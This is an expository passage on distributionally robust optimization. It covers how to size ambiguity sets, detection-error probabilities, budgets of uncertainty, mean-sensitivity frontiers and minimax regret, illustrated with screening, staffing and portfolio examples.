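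The large losses in this problem come from rare days of very high demand, when the shop runs out. Ordering 44 units instead of the ordinary 24 makes these losses smaller and reduces the chi-squared sensitivity from 211 to 186, but it also lowers expected profit from 13.2 to 3.3. The budgeted solution, ordering 18 units, makes the shortages worse. It counts as robust under the budgeted set because it narrows the gap between the average result and the best one, partly by lowering the best one. The highest possible profit is 8 times the order, so it falls from 192 to 144. Judged by the chi-squared sensitivity, ordering 18 units is less robust than ordering 24.

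Robust solutions do not always conflict like this. The same researchers used 1,082 months of returns to build portfolios from 30 industry stock indices, minimizing the average loss in the worst 10% of months. Total variation, chi-squared and budgeted sets all gave portfolios with lower total variation sensitivity than the ordinary portfolio, and the total variation set reduced it most efficiently.

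Gotoh and colleagues recommend first finding where the distribution of costs under the ordinary solution is most spread out, then choosing a set whose sensitivity measures that part. This would have led the shop to avoid the budgeted set. They also use the trade-off between expected cost and sensitivity to choose the radius. Their method shows where a decision is fragile, but not which changes are likely in deployment, and a danger absent from the data will not appear in the cost distribution.

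### Removing implausible distributions

A ball around the nominal distribution usually contains many distributions that the designer has good reason to rule out. Excluding them can lower the worst-case loss without giving up coverage, if the reason is correct.

One approach lets only some parts of the distribution change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use it to test a finished model on existing data. The user names variables Z whose distribution stays fixed, variables W whose distribution given Z may change, and the share s of cases that nature must keep. Nature then keeps the cases with the highest expected loss, but it has to keep the same share s for every value of Z. If μ(W, Z) is the expected loss given both sets of variables, and η(Z) is the cutoff that separates the worst share s of cases with that Z, the worst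 case is

*E[η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)/s].*

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are older, and doctors order a certain blood test for half of each age group. A diagnostic model has these expected losses:

| Patients | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Older | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average loss is 0.12. If any half of the patients can remain, the worst case is the older half, with a loss of 0.20. If the mix of ages must stay the same, the worst case is the untested patients, with a loss of 0.18. The 0.18 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what happens if doctors stop ordering the test, because the 0.20 is the loss at a hospital with no younger patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same contrast with a real diagnostic model. The age distribution in the worst case differed greatly from the original data under covariate shift, but not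 under a change in test ordering.

The user of this method has to know which parts of the distribution will stay the same. If the new hospital orders fewer tests and also has older patients, its distribution lies outside the set. To interpret the result as the effect of a new testing policy, the user also has to include in Z the information doctors use when ordering tests. Because the method reweights existing cases, it cannot estimate performance in an intensive care unit from emergency department data alone.

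An ordinary ball limits errors in every direction, including those that do not affect the cost. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, instead use the loss to define the set. They start from a candidate solution and include every distribution under which its expected cost is below a limit. If the candidate is 10 hours of staffing, the set might contain all distributions of workload with an average backlog of at most 1.2 hours. Probability can shift freely among the quiet days, because that leaves the backlog unchanged. The data only have to support a limit on one average, which permits a tighter bound at the same confidence.

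A poor candidate can make the bound loose, though it stays valid. A designer could infer little about the backlog with 10 hours of staffing from a limit on the backlog with 5. More seriously, the method assumes independent samples from the distribution that the system will meet. Under distribution shift, the designer would need a trustworthy limit on the candidate's expected cost in deployment, which is close to what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

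Independence between parts of a system can also narrow the set. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) builds a separate Wasserstein ball for each independent component and combines distributions from these balls into joint distributions. If each of five balls contains its component's true distribution with 99% probability, the combined set contains the true joint distribution with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The combined set shrinks faster as data accumulate because each ball covers only a few dimensions.

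If the components are not independent, the simplest version of the set may not cover the danger at all. Suppose each of two review sites is overloaded on 10% of days. If the sites were independent, both would be overloaded on 1% of days, but if the same surge in cases hits both, the figure could be 10%. Enlarging the balls does not help, because the sites are still independent under every joint distribution in the set.

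*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the possible cases into regions and limits how far probability can move from each one. With a single overall limit, all the permitted movement can occur in the region that matters most to the decision. In a simulation, Papagoudis and Boskos placed two fire stations, each responsible for part of a city, using 100 recorded incidents per trial. They sized both kinds of set to contain the true distribution with 70% confidence. The ordinary Wasserstein set had a radius of 0.319, and the new set had limits of 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109 in three regions. Over 100 trials, the local limits led to a lower true expected cost 93% of the time for one station and 68% for the other.

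The simulation's setup favoured the method, because the researchers calibrated the limits on a narrow class of distributions that included the true one. A designer who assumes the wrong class could set a region's limit too low and lose coverage. Also, no formula yet guarantees coverage for a given number of samples.

Data from several sources can narrow the set further. A group set treats each source as a possible deployment population, whereas Şen and colleagues use all the sources to narrow down one target population. For example, a small hospital might have a few records of its own and many from a large medical centre with different patients. The designer builds a set of distributions around each source, with a radius that reflects how far the source may be from the target, and keeps only the distributions in every set.

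When sets are intersected, the deployment distribution has to lie in all of them, so one radius that is too small is enough to exclude it. If the radii are badly wrong, the sets may have no member in common, and the guarantee then applies to no distribution. Şen and colleagues warn that their practical method, which computes an upper limit on the worst case, can still return an ordinary-looking finite number when this happens. It detects the problem only when the sets disagree about means or about variances and correlations. Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls are especially hard to combine. Each ball contains only distributions over the values observed in its own sample, and two independent samples of a continuous quantity almost never share a value, so the balls do not overlap at any radius. For Wasserstein balls, the designer can avoid an empty overlap by picking a compromise distribution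 and making every radius large enough to reach it, but the combined set may still exclude the deployment distribution.

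## How far data can set the size

The radii in the staffing example were arbitrary. After choosing a kind of set, a designer still has to choose its radius, and there is a well-developed statistical method for doing so when the only worry is that the sample was small.

### Radii for sampling error

Suppose cases fall into k kinds. In a sample of n cases, kind i has a share p̂ᵢ, while its true share is pᵢ. Pearson's classic test of fit adds up n(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ over all kinds. In large samples this sum follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the true shares are. When the two sets of shares are close, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is about half of Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, so Pearson's sum is about 2n times the divergence. In about 95% of samples, the divergence is therefore no larger than

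*(95% quantile of chi-squared with k − 1 degrees of freedom) / 2n,*

and a Kullback-Leibler set with this radius has 95% coverage.

The screening test had two kinds of case and n = 400. The quantile is 3.84, so the radius is 3.84/800, or about 0.0048. The set contains every share of unusual cases from about 3.0% to 7.3%. Automation's worst-case expected loss is 0.0238, compared with 0.0195 under the nominal distribution, and automation is still the best option.

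The radius grows with the number of kinds. If the operator sorted the same 400 cases into 10 kinds, the quantile would be 16.9 and the radius 0.021. With 100 kinds, the quantile would be 123 and the radius 0.154, though the approximation would be poor with only four cases per kind. The method fails for a continuous quantity such as a blood value. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample then contains the true distribution with probability zero. Every distribution in the ball gives some probability to the exact values in the sample, but a continuous distribution gives none to any single value.

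Wasserstein sets can contain continuous distributions because they allow values to move. To size them, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. If each case consists of d numbers and extreme values are rare enough, the radius needed for a confidence level of 1 − β in large samples is

*(ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(2, d)).*

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. The case d = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula. The radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/max(2, d)).

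Halving the radius takes four times as much data in one dimension and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much in ten. A hospital with 1,000 patient records, each with ten blood values, would need about a million to halve its radius. This happens because a sample leaves most of a ten-dimensional space empty, so probability has to move a long way from the typical true case to the nearest sampled one. Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate of shrinkage is essentially the best possible, so a cleverer proof could not remove the problem.

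Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula in practice because it makes decisions too conservative. The known constants are larger than necessary, the formula doesn't account for what the sample looks like, and the bound can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap, which derive decisions from some of the cases in the sample and check them on others.

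### A valid bound without coverage

The last of those three reasons matters most. Coverage makes the bound hold for every possible decision at once, including many that nobody would consider. The operator needs the bound to hold only for the decision actually chosen, so coverage is sufficient but not necessary.

An operator with the 400 cases sorted into 100 kinds may want to bound only the average loss of one particular system. The radius of 0.154 is the one needed for coverage, which requires all 100 shares to be right at once. The average loss is a single number, with the sampling error of a single average. Henry Lam, whose results Kuhn and colleagues summarize, showed that the quantile for one degree of freedom is enough to give a valid confidence interval for the lowest achievable expected loss in large samples. With n = 400, the radius is then 3.84/(2n), or 0.0048, however many kinds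 of case there are. The result extends to continuous quantities, even though the set then almost never contains the true distribution.

This works because the worst case is approximately the ordinary 95% confidence limit. For a small radius ρ, the worst case over a Kullback-Leibler set is about the average loss plus √(2ρ × the variance of the loss). With ρ = 3.84/2n, that becomes the average loss plus 1.96 standard deviations divided by √n. For automation, this formula gives 0.0236, close to the 0.0238 found above.

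Jose Blanchet and several co-authors found a similar shortcut for Wasserstein sets. They measure the distance from the sample to the nearest distribution that agrees with the truth about the quantity of interest. That distribution is often much closer than the true one. Suppose the quantity is the average workload, and the sample average is 0.3 hours too low. Adding 0.3 hours to every day in the sample corrects it, so the distance is 0.3. The sampling error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whether the data have one dimension or ten, and the radius can shrink at the same rate.

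Rui Gao starts with a bound for each decision separately, using a Wasserstein radius proportional to 1/√n, and then extends it to all the decisions under consideration. The extension is necessary because the designer chooses after seeing the data, and so tends to pick a decision that looks better on the sample than it really is. With three options, as in the screening example, the designer can require 98.3% confidence for each, which limits the chance of any bound failing to 5%. A neural network has far more possible settings, and the correction depends on how varied the resulting models are.

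In a 2019 paper on Bayesian sets, Vishal Gupta showed that sets built as confidence regions are larger than a Bayesian version of the guarantee requires, by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. The example with 100 kinds shows the same effect. The radius is 0.154 with coverage and 0.0048 without it, a factor of 32, which makes the margin added to the average loss nearly six times as large.

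### Sampling radii under a lasting shift

All of these radii go to zero as the sample grows, so they give no protection against a shift that persists.

In the screening example, automation stops being the best option when the share of unusual cases reaches about 15.4%. A distribution with that share has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.075 from the nominal one, nearly 16 times the 95% radius. More testing at the old site would shrink the set, leaving it further from the share that would change the decision. With 4,000 test cases and the same estimate, the radius would be 0.00048, and the divergence would be 156 times the radius.

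Raising the confidence level doesn't solve the problem either. To reach a radius of 0.075 with 400 cases, the operator would have to set the allowed chance of sampling error at about one in 100 trillion, and with 4,000 cases even that level would give a radius far below 0.075. Cross-validation has the same limitation, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the others. A designer who worries about shift needs a rule based on something other than the size of the test sample.

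### Detection-error probabilities

In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) use detection-error probabilities to decide how much robustness to errors in an economic model is plausible. A statistician sees n cases and picks whichever distribution, the nominal one or a rival, makes them more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of the chance of picking the rival when the nominal distribution is true and the chance of picking the nominal distribution when the rival is true. It is 50% for identical distributions and close to zero for very different ones. The rule is to guard against rivals that are hard to tell apart from the nominal distribution, such as those with a detection-error probability of at least 5%.

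In Hansen and Sargent's original version, the rival is the worst case for a particular decision. This helps interpret θ, the number that sets the penalty in multiplier preferences. At θ = 0.2, the worst case for automation has 12% unusual cases. With 400 observations, a statistician would confuse that share with 5% only about 0.5% of the time. If the standard is a detection-error probability of 5%, the operator is being too cautious. Raising θ to 0.30 lowers the worst case to 9% unusual cases and raises the detection-error probability to about 5%. At θ = 0.05, the worst case has 70% unusual cases, which a statistician would almost never confuse with 5%.

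The same θ guards different options against different shares. At θ = 0.2, the worst case for partial review has only 6.6% unusual cases, because partial review loses less from them. Bonhomme and Weidner (2018), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, instead fix one set for the whole model, in which every member has a detection-error probability of at least p. For the screening example, their formula gives a Kullback-Leibler radius of

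*2(Φ⁻¹(p))²/n,*

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. At p = 5%, the radius is 0.0135 and the set reaches a share of about 9%. At p = 1%, it is 0.027 and the set reaches about 11%. Where the data say little about some feature of a model, departures in that feature are hard to detect, and the set widens to allow for them.

To decide between the nominal 5% and a share of 15%, the statistician would choose 15% after seeing 37 or more unusual cases out of 400, and 5% otherwise. This rule is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so it leaves 15% out of the set at any usual value of p. The test cases are very unlikely to have come from a site with a 15% share, but that has little bearing on the share at the next site, which may well be 15%. Automation's expected loss there would be 0.0385, compared with a bound of 0.0271 for the set that reaches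 9%.

At p = 5%, the detection rule's radius is 3.29²/2n, the same as the sampling rule's radius at 99.9% confidence. The detection rule is therefore a cautious version of the sampling rule, and its radius also shrinks as 1/n. With 1,600 test cases, the set would reach only about 7%.

Economists have a better reason to use this rule. They often assume that future data will come from the same economy as past data, and they worry that their model describes that economy badly. An error large enough to be obvious in the data would already have led them to change the model, so it makes sense to leave such errors out of the set. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a textbook chapter that draws on a paper by Hansen and Sargent, notes that even plentiful data may include little evidence on what matters for a decision. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* uses the rule to study whether high returns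 on risky assets reflect a dislike of well-understood fluctuations or doubts about the model of consumption growth.

Bonhomme and Weidner defend their choice of p with a similar argument from the statisticians Peter Huber and Elvezio Ronchetti, who would use robustness to guard against small departures and handle large ones through diagnosis and better modelling. An operator could divide the work the same way by applying the calculation to monitoring after deployment. With about 90 cases from the new site, the operator could distinguish a 15% share from a 5% share with a detection-error probability of 5%. The set would then have to cover only the shifts that monitoring could miss. This works if the operator can recognize unusual cases soon after they arrive, change the system quickly, and bear the losses in the meantime.

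A related problem arises when a designer sets one limit on the total divergence over an unlimited future. A permanent rise from 5% to 15% adds 0.07 to the total with every case, so it would exceed a limit of 1 at the 15th case and any finite limit eventually. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* explains that such a limit allows only temporary departures from the nominal distribution. Giving less weight to divergence in the distant future also allows lasting departures.

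### Past sites and held-out sites

Data from several environments can show how much environments differ. Suppose the supplier of the screening system has measured the share of unusual cases at five earlier sites and found 3%, 4%, 5%, 7% and 12%. The site with 12% has a divergence of 0.038 from the nominal distribution. A set with that radius is far larger than the one for sampling error, and testing more cases at each site would not shrink it.

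If a new site is like a random draw from the same population as five earlier sites, the chance that its share exceeds the highest of their five is one in six, because all six sites are equally likely to have the highest share. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 earlier sites. The chance depends only on the number of sites, so a million cases from each of the five would leave it at one in six.

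Measured distances also include sampling error. Two samples from the same hospital will appear to be some distance apart, and in ten dimensions the Wasserstein distance between them can be large. A designer can estimate this error by splitting one site's data at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

A designer with data from only a few sites may want a set that reaches beyond anything seen so far. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) describes a common practice in which researchers limit the possible shift to some multiple of the shifts among their training environments. Choosing the multiple is again a judgement. In the screening example, a multiple of 1 leaves automation as the best option. A multiple of 2 gives a radius of just over 0.075, barely enough to make partial review the robust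 choice.

Multiplying past shifts also extends the set only in directions in which the data have already shifted. Suppose a model's training hospitals differ in the age of their patients but all use the same laboratory equipment. No multiple of those differences covers a hospital with different equipment. Kostin and colleagues analyse this problem in a linear model in which the inputs shift between environments while their true effect on the outcome stays the same. Hidden factors influence both the inputs and the outcome, so an ordinary regression gets the effect wrong. Shifts between environments help separate the true effect from the hidden factors, but only for the combinations of inputs that shifted. For other combinations, several effects fit the training data equally well.

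Their method takes the worst case over all the effects that fit the data, as well as over the permitted shifts. In tests on gene-expression data, it generalized better than existing robust methods, whose error rose further above the lowest achievable error as a larger fraction of the test data came from unseen environments. The method still needs a limit on the shift in the new directions, and the training data cannot provide that limit.

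Past periods can be used instead of past sites, but they have the same limitation. A designer choosing the size of a set for the hospital in Linz in October 2020, just before the share of positive cases jumped, would have had less than a year of pandemic data. Any multiple based on that data would have been largely a guess.

A designer can also set the radius using losses instead of distances. The designer leaves out one site at a time, takes the average share of unusual cases at the other four as the nominal share, and finds the smallest radius at which automation's bound holds at the site left out. For the sites with 3%, 4% and 5%, a radius of zero is enough, because the other four have a higher average share. The site with 7% needs a radius below 0.001, and the site with 12% needs 0.042. The set does not have to cover the site left out, because a site with very few unusual cases may lie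 outside the set but cannot break the bound.

However, the result depends heavily on one site. If the supplier had never worked at the site with 12%, the same procedure would have given a radius of about 0.01. A designer should drop such a site as an outlier only if there is good reason to think that nothing like it will happen again.

### Expert scenarios

People who know the new environment can sometimes describe the shift directly. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, give two examples. A medical study may include too many elderly men, but the researchers know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. A manufacturer may expect a recession to reduce demand by at least a certain percentage.

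Their method uses such knowledge to choose a new nominal distribution: the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old data among all distributions that satisfy the known condition. In the staffing example, suppose the manager knows that a new clinic will raise the average daily work from 7 hours to at least 8. The closest distribution to the ten test days then has an average of exactly 8 hours. It makes the 14-hour day about 1.5 times as likely and raises the average backlog from 0.6 to 0.86 hours. The designer then builds a set around this new distribution, with a radius that only has to cover sampling error. The probability that the bound fails falls roughly as e^(−rn), where r is the radius and n is the number of samples.

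The guarantee applies to the distribution the method selects. If the clinic raises the average to 10 hours, the manager's statement was true, but the method will have chosen the smallest increase compatible with it. When the known condition is a lower limit on something harmful, a cautious designer should therefore add an upper limit and take the worst case between the two. For the screening system, an expert might judge that no more than 20% of cases at the new site will be unusual, which corresponds to a radius of 0.14.

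| Rule | Radius | Highest share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, 95% confidence | 0.0048 | 7.3% |
| Detection-error probability of 5% | 0.0135 | 9% |
| Detection-error probability of 1% | 0.027 | 11% |
| Farthest of five past sites | 0.038 | 12% |
| Twice the distance to that site | 0.075 | 15.4% |
| Expert's upper limit | 0.14 | 20% |

*Kullback-Leibler radii for the screening example, around a nominal share of 5%.*

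The first three rows use only the 400 test cases, and none comes close to changing the operator's choice. The other three use information about other sites or the new one. An expert's limit has no statistical confidence level and may be wrong. But unlike records of past sites, it can reflect a change that has never happened before, such as a new law that sends a different group of people to the site.

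### Why some information about the shift is necessary

No statistical method can determine the right size for the set from the test data alone. Suppose two operators have identical test data, but one is about to deploy at a site with 5% unusual cases and the other at a site with 40%. Any method that uses only the test data gives both the same radius. If the set reaches 40%, it leads the first operator to choose full human review, with an expected loss of 0.05 instead of the 0.0195 expected with automation. If it does not reach 40%, the second operator has no guarantee. Even a set that reaches 40% may not cover a third operator's site with 60%. Only the set of all distributions covers every such site, and that set always leads to full review.

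Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general, and Kostin and colleagues say generalization is impossible without further assumptions about the test distribution. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) makes the milder claim that a guarantee against arbitrary shift is possible but very conservative, and that assumptions about the structure of the shift, such as covariate shift, make it less conservative.

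The information needed can be quite limited. The screening operator needs only a trustworthy statement that the share at the new site will stay below 15.4%, not an estimate of the share itself. Li and colleagues derive settings for robust methods from partial knowledge of a shift's size or direction. Inputs from the new site can help even before anyone knows the correct outputs, and in Kostin and colleagues' linear model they are enough to calculate the limit on the shift directly. An operator will usually learn more about the right size for the set from a few hundred cases collected at the new site before deployment than from any number of further cases at the old one.

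## What an oversized set costs

An operator who cannot collect cases from the new site may choose a very large set to be safe. In the screening example, a set that allows for up to 40% unusual cases leads to full human review, which is wasteful if the share turns out to be 5%.

Critics call such choices over-conservative, but Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that the field has no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers mean that the set is large and others that its worst-case loss is high, neither of which is necessarily a fault. Three complaints do point to a fault: the decision performs worse on average, the bound is too loose to be useful, or an implausible member of the set determines the choice. A set can have one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own test.

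### Testing for each complaint

To test for lost average performance, the designer compares the robust choice with the alternatives under conditions that seem likely. The nominal distribution alone is an unfair test, because the ordinary choice is by definition the best one there. Suppose the new site has a share of either 5% or 40%. Automation has the lowest average loss if the probability of 40% is below about 30%, and partial review has the lowest from there to 81%. Full review is best only above 81%, and an operator who included 40% as a precaution probably does not think it that likely. (In a system that makes many decisions in a row, these losses can also compound.)

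A bound can be too loose even when the decision is right. With a limit of 15%, maxmin still selects automation, so the operator gives up no performance, but the bound is 0.0385, about twice the expected loss under the nominal distribution. If a regulator requires a bound of 0.03, the operator cannot deploy the system, even though its actual loss would probably be below that level. The operator can check for this problem by comparing the bound with the loss on new data, then asking whether a tighter bound would change anyone's decision. Tsang and Shehadeh use this gap between guaranteed and actual cost to measure how conservative their own solutions are. Some gap is unavoidable because the bound also has to hold in bad conditions.

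If the complaint is that the set includes implausible distributions, the designer finds the one that produces the worst case, removes it and others like it, and checks whether the choice changes. Tsang and Shehadeh point out that under many popular sets, this worst-case distribution has only a few possible values, even if the real quantity varies continuously. In the staffing example, the worst average backlog for the set with a fixed mean and standard deviation was 1.0 hours, and it came from a distribution with only two possible workloads. A bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.52 hours.

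That strange distribution hardly affects the staffing decision, though. Raising staffing from 10 to 12 hours cuts the worst-case backlog by 0.30 hours and the backlog under the bell-shaped distribution by 0.32. The bound is loose, but the operator would value the extra hours about equally under either distribution. But in the screening example, the case for full review depends entirely on shares above one third, so an operator who can rule those out should switch to partial review.

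### Budgets of uncertainty

When a set contains individual values instead of distributions, its worst case often has every uncertain number at its limit at once. Suppose 200 clinics send work to one review centre. Each clinic normally needs 1 hour of reviewers' time a day but may need anything from 0.5 to 1.5 hours. The normal total is 200 hours a day. The centre needs 300 to cover every case, but it would use all 300 only if every clinic needed 1.5 hours on the same day.

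Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a remedy in 2004. The designer sets a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and guards only against cases in which at most Γ of the numbers move all the way to their limits. (If Γ is not a whole number, one more may move part of the way.) With a budget of 43, the worst total is 200 + 43 × 0.5 = 221.5 hours, so the safety margin falls from 100 hours to 21.5.

The margin also gives protection when all 200 clinics deviate by smaller amounts. Let each clinic's deviation be a fraction of its maximum, between −1 and 1. The centre runs short only if these fractions add up to more than 43. If the clinics vary independently, and each is as likely to be above its normal value by a given amount as below it, high and low values mostly cancel. For n uncertain numbers, the chance of running short is then at most

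*e^(−Γ²/2n).*

With n = 200 and Γ = 43, this is just under 1%. Bertsimas and Sim also give a sharper formula, under which a budget of about 34 is enough for the same limit. The budget is a smaller share of n when n is large, because it grows with the square root of n. Under the simple formula, a 1% limit requires a budget of 136 for 2,000 clinics (7%) and 14 for 20 clinics (70%).

This result depends on the assumptions of independence and symmetry, and a cause that affects every clinic can break either one. Suppose that on 5% of days a flu outbreak adds 0.15 hours at every clinic, and on another 5% of days a holiday removes the same amount. Each clinic's workload is still symmetric, so studying the clinics one at a time would not reveal a problem. But an outbreak adds 30 hours to the total, and the centre runs short on about 5% of days instead of fewer than 1%. A permanent change in one direction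 is worse. If a new referral rule adds 0.15 hours at every clinic, the average total becomes 230 hours and the centre runs short on most days, even if the clinics remain independent.

Distribution shift usually has a common cause, such as a new disease, a new policy or a software update. A designer who can identify that cause can guard against it in full and apply the budget only to the remaining uncertainty. If the common change is at most 0.15 hours per clinic and each clinic's own deviation is at most 0.35, the centre needs 200 + 30 + 43 × 0.35, or about 245 hours, which is well above 221.5 but still much less than 300.

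*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) gives an example of how a budget set can look over-cautious and then prove useful. An investor divides money between ten risky assets and cash to seek a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. The researchers used 300 months of past returns to compare portfolios from three robust methods with exact solutions for the historical distribution. The portfolios from the budget set generally looked conservative when judged on the historical data.

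The researchers then multiplied each return by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. A return here is an investment's value after a month divided by its value before, so 1% is a substantial change. The budget set's trade-off hardly changed, while the exact solutions' probability of loss rose by as much as 5–6%. With factors between 0.98 and 1.02, at least one robust method beat the exact solution at every level of return tested. An investor who had judged the methods only on the historical data would have rejected the one least affected by errors. However, the researchers drew a separate factor for each return, which is the kind of error a budget handles best. A market crash, which lowers most returns together, would be a harder test.

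### Why a little robustness can be cheap

The performance lost to robustness need not rise steadily with the radius. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) studies decisions that maximize a reward, using the kind of penalty found in multiplier preferences. Its robustness parameter δ is 1/θ, so δ = 0 is ordinary optimization and larger values give more cautious decisions.

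At the ordinary solution, the average reward is at its peak, and a small step away from a peak loses very little. The variance of the reward is usually not at its lowest point there, so the same step can reduce it at a steady rate. With a relative-entropy penalty and ample data, a small δ has two effects:

- the average reward falls by about ½Kδ²;
- the variance of the reward falls by about 2Kδ.

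K is a positive number that depends on the problem. If K is 1, setting δ to 0.1 lowers the average by 0.005 and the variance by 0.2. Doubling δ doubles the reduction in variance but quadruples the loss in the average. For this type of penalty, the variance is the decision's worst-case sensitivity.

With limited data, the average reward changes by a further small amount that is proportional to δ and shrinks as the sample grows. This change can give a robust decision a higher average reward than an ordinary one. A decision based on a sample varies around the best one, and that variation lowers the average reward because the reward falls on both sides of its peak. Robustness sometimes moves the decision to a flatter region, where variation lowers the average less. Gotoh and colleagues expect any such improvement to be small compared with the reduction in variance.

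The result requires a smooth reward with a single peak and a decision that can move freely in small steps. The screening operator has three separate options, and moving from automation to partial review raises the nominal expected loss from 0.0195 to 0.033 in one step. Even if the operator could apply partial review to any fraction of the cases, each extra 1%, including the first, would add the same amount to the expected loss, and automating every case would be at the end of the available range, not at a smooth peak.

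### Choosing a radius from a frontier

Since the first steps are often cheap and later ones expensive, a designer can look for the point where the price starts to climb. A mean-sensitivity frontier plots average performance against sensitivity for decisions made with different radii. In the work of Gotoh and colleagues, sensitivity is the variance of the reward. They estimate the frontier with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the old one:

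1. Draw n cases at random from the n original cases, allowing repeats.
2. Find the robust decision for this new sample at each of several values of δ.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each decision's reward on the original data.
4. Repeat many times and average the results for each δ, adding to the variance the amount by which the means differ between samples.

The designer then picks a value of δ beyond which further reductions in variance would lower the average reward too much. In one example, Gotoh and colleagues built portfolios from ten groups of industry stocks, using 50 months of returns up to June 1972. Judging by the frontier, a good δ was between 2 and 5. Choosing δ to maximize the estimated average reward gave 0, or no robustness. Sets sized for 90%, 95% and 99% confidence corresponded to δ values of 30, 31 and 33.

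In three later periods of about 50 months each, the portfolios based on those confidence levels had low variance but substantially lower average utility. Confidence levels did badly because they depend only on how well the set covers the true distribution, not on how much the extra caution lowers average utility. The researchers also found that small values of δ made a model for diagnosing breast cancer perform much less variably, while lowering its average performance only slightly. Gotoh and colleagues later extended the frontier to other measures of sensitivity. They add that a large loss in average performance from extra caution can be a reason to change the system itself, for example by giving a shop the right to return unsold stock.

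The frontier is good evidence of lost average performance, but the bootstrap, like cross-validation, only reuses old cases. If an expert warns that the share of unusual cases could reach 20%, developers can use a frontier built from the old site's data to estimate how much average performance they would lose by preparing for that share, but not to check whether the warning is right.

### Blending a trusted distribution with the worst case

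Tsang and Shehadeh propose a compromise for designers who partly trust the nominal distribution. The designer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimizes

*(1 − w) × (expected loss under the nominal distribution) + w × (worst-case expected loss).*

A weight of 0 gives ordinary optimization and a weight of 1 gives DRO. Alpha-maxmin also averages two figures, but it combines the worst case with the best case, and the best case may be as implausible as the worst.

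In the screening example, with a nominal share of 0.05 and an upper limit of 0.40, the blend scores each option at q = 0.05 + 0.35w, where w is the weight on the worst case. It selects automation for weights below about 0.30, partial review from there to 0.81, and full review above that. These thresholds are the same as for the site with either 5% or 40% unusual cases, because w has the same role as the probability of the worst case. The operator can therefore think of the weight as that probability, although in other problems each option may have a different worst case.

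The blend is equivalent to DRO over a smaller set, in which each member is a mixture of the nominal distribution and a member of the original set. For the usual sets centred on the nominal distribution, the blended bound rises with w, fastest at first. The screening bound rises from 0.0195 at w = 0 to 0.05 at w = 1, and is halfway between them at about w = 0.23.

A suitable weight can also correct a DRO estimate that is too high on average. Ordinary optimization tends to underestimate the lowest achievable loss because it picks whichever decision looks best on the sample. If the DRO estimate is too high, some weight in between must give an estimate that is right on average. Tsang and Shehadeh acknowledge that this weight is difficult to find in practice, and it depends heavily on the set. In a simulated stock-ordering problem with ten observations, every positive weight reduced the bias when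 the set fixed the mean and variance. With a Wasserstein set whose radius was twice the average demand, only weights up to 0.09 did. In further stock-ordering and portfolio tests, some intermediate weights gave lower costs on new data than either ordinary optimization or DRO.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. At w = 0.5, the blended set covers shares only up to 0.225, which bounds partial review's expected loss at 0.0435. At a share of 0.40, which only the original set covers, that loss would be 0.054. The weight that removes the bias also goes to zero as the sample grows, so it suits sampling error but not a lasting shift.

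### Minimax regret

Minimax regret keeps the whole set but changes what counts as a bad result. The regret of an option at a given q is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any available option at that q. The rule selects the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest. With q between 0 and 0.40, each option's regret is largest at one end of the range:

| Option | Loss at q = 0 | Regret at q = 0 | Loss at q = 0.40 | Regret at q = 0.40 | Largest regret |
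|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0.010 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Partial review | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.004 | **0.020** |
| Full human review | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.040 |

Maxmin selects full review because it has the lowest loss at q = 0.40. Minimax regret also counts the reviewers' time wasted if hardly any cases are unusual, so it selects partial review.

An oversized set therefore does less damage under minimax regret. With a lower limit of 0, maxmin switches to full review once the upper limit passes one third, while minimax regret selects automation for upper limits below about 0.31 and partial review above that. Even when q can take any value up to 1, full review only ties with partial review. Minimax regret also depends on the lower limit, so it would select full review if the operator knew that q was between 0.30 and 0.40.

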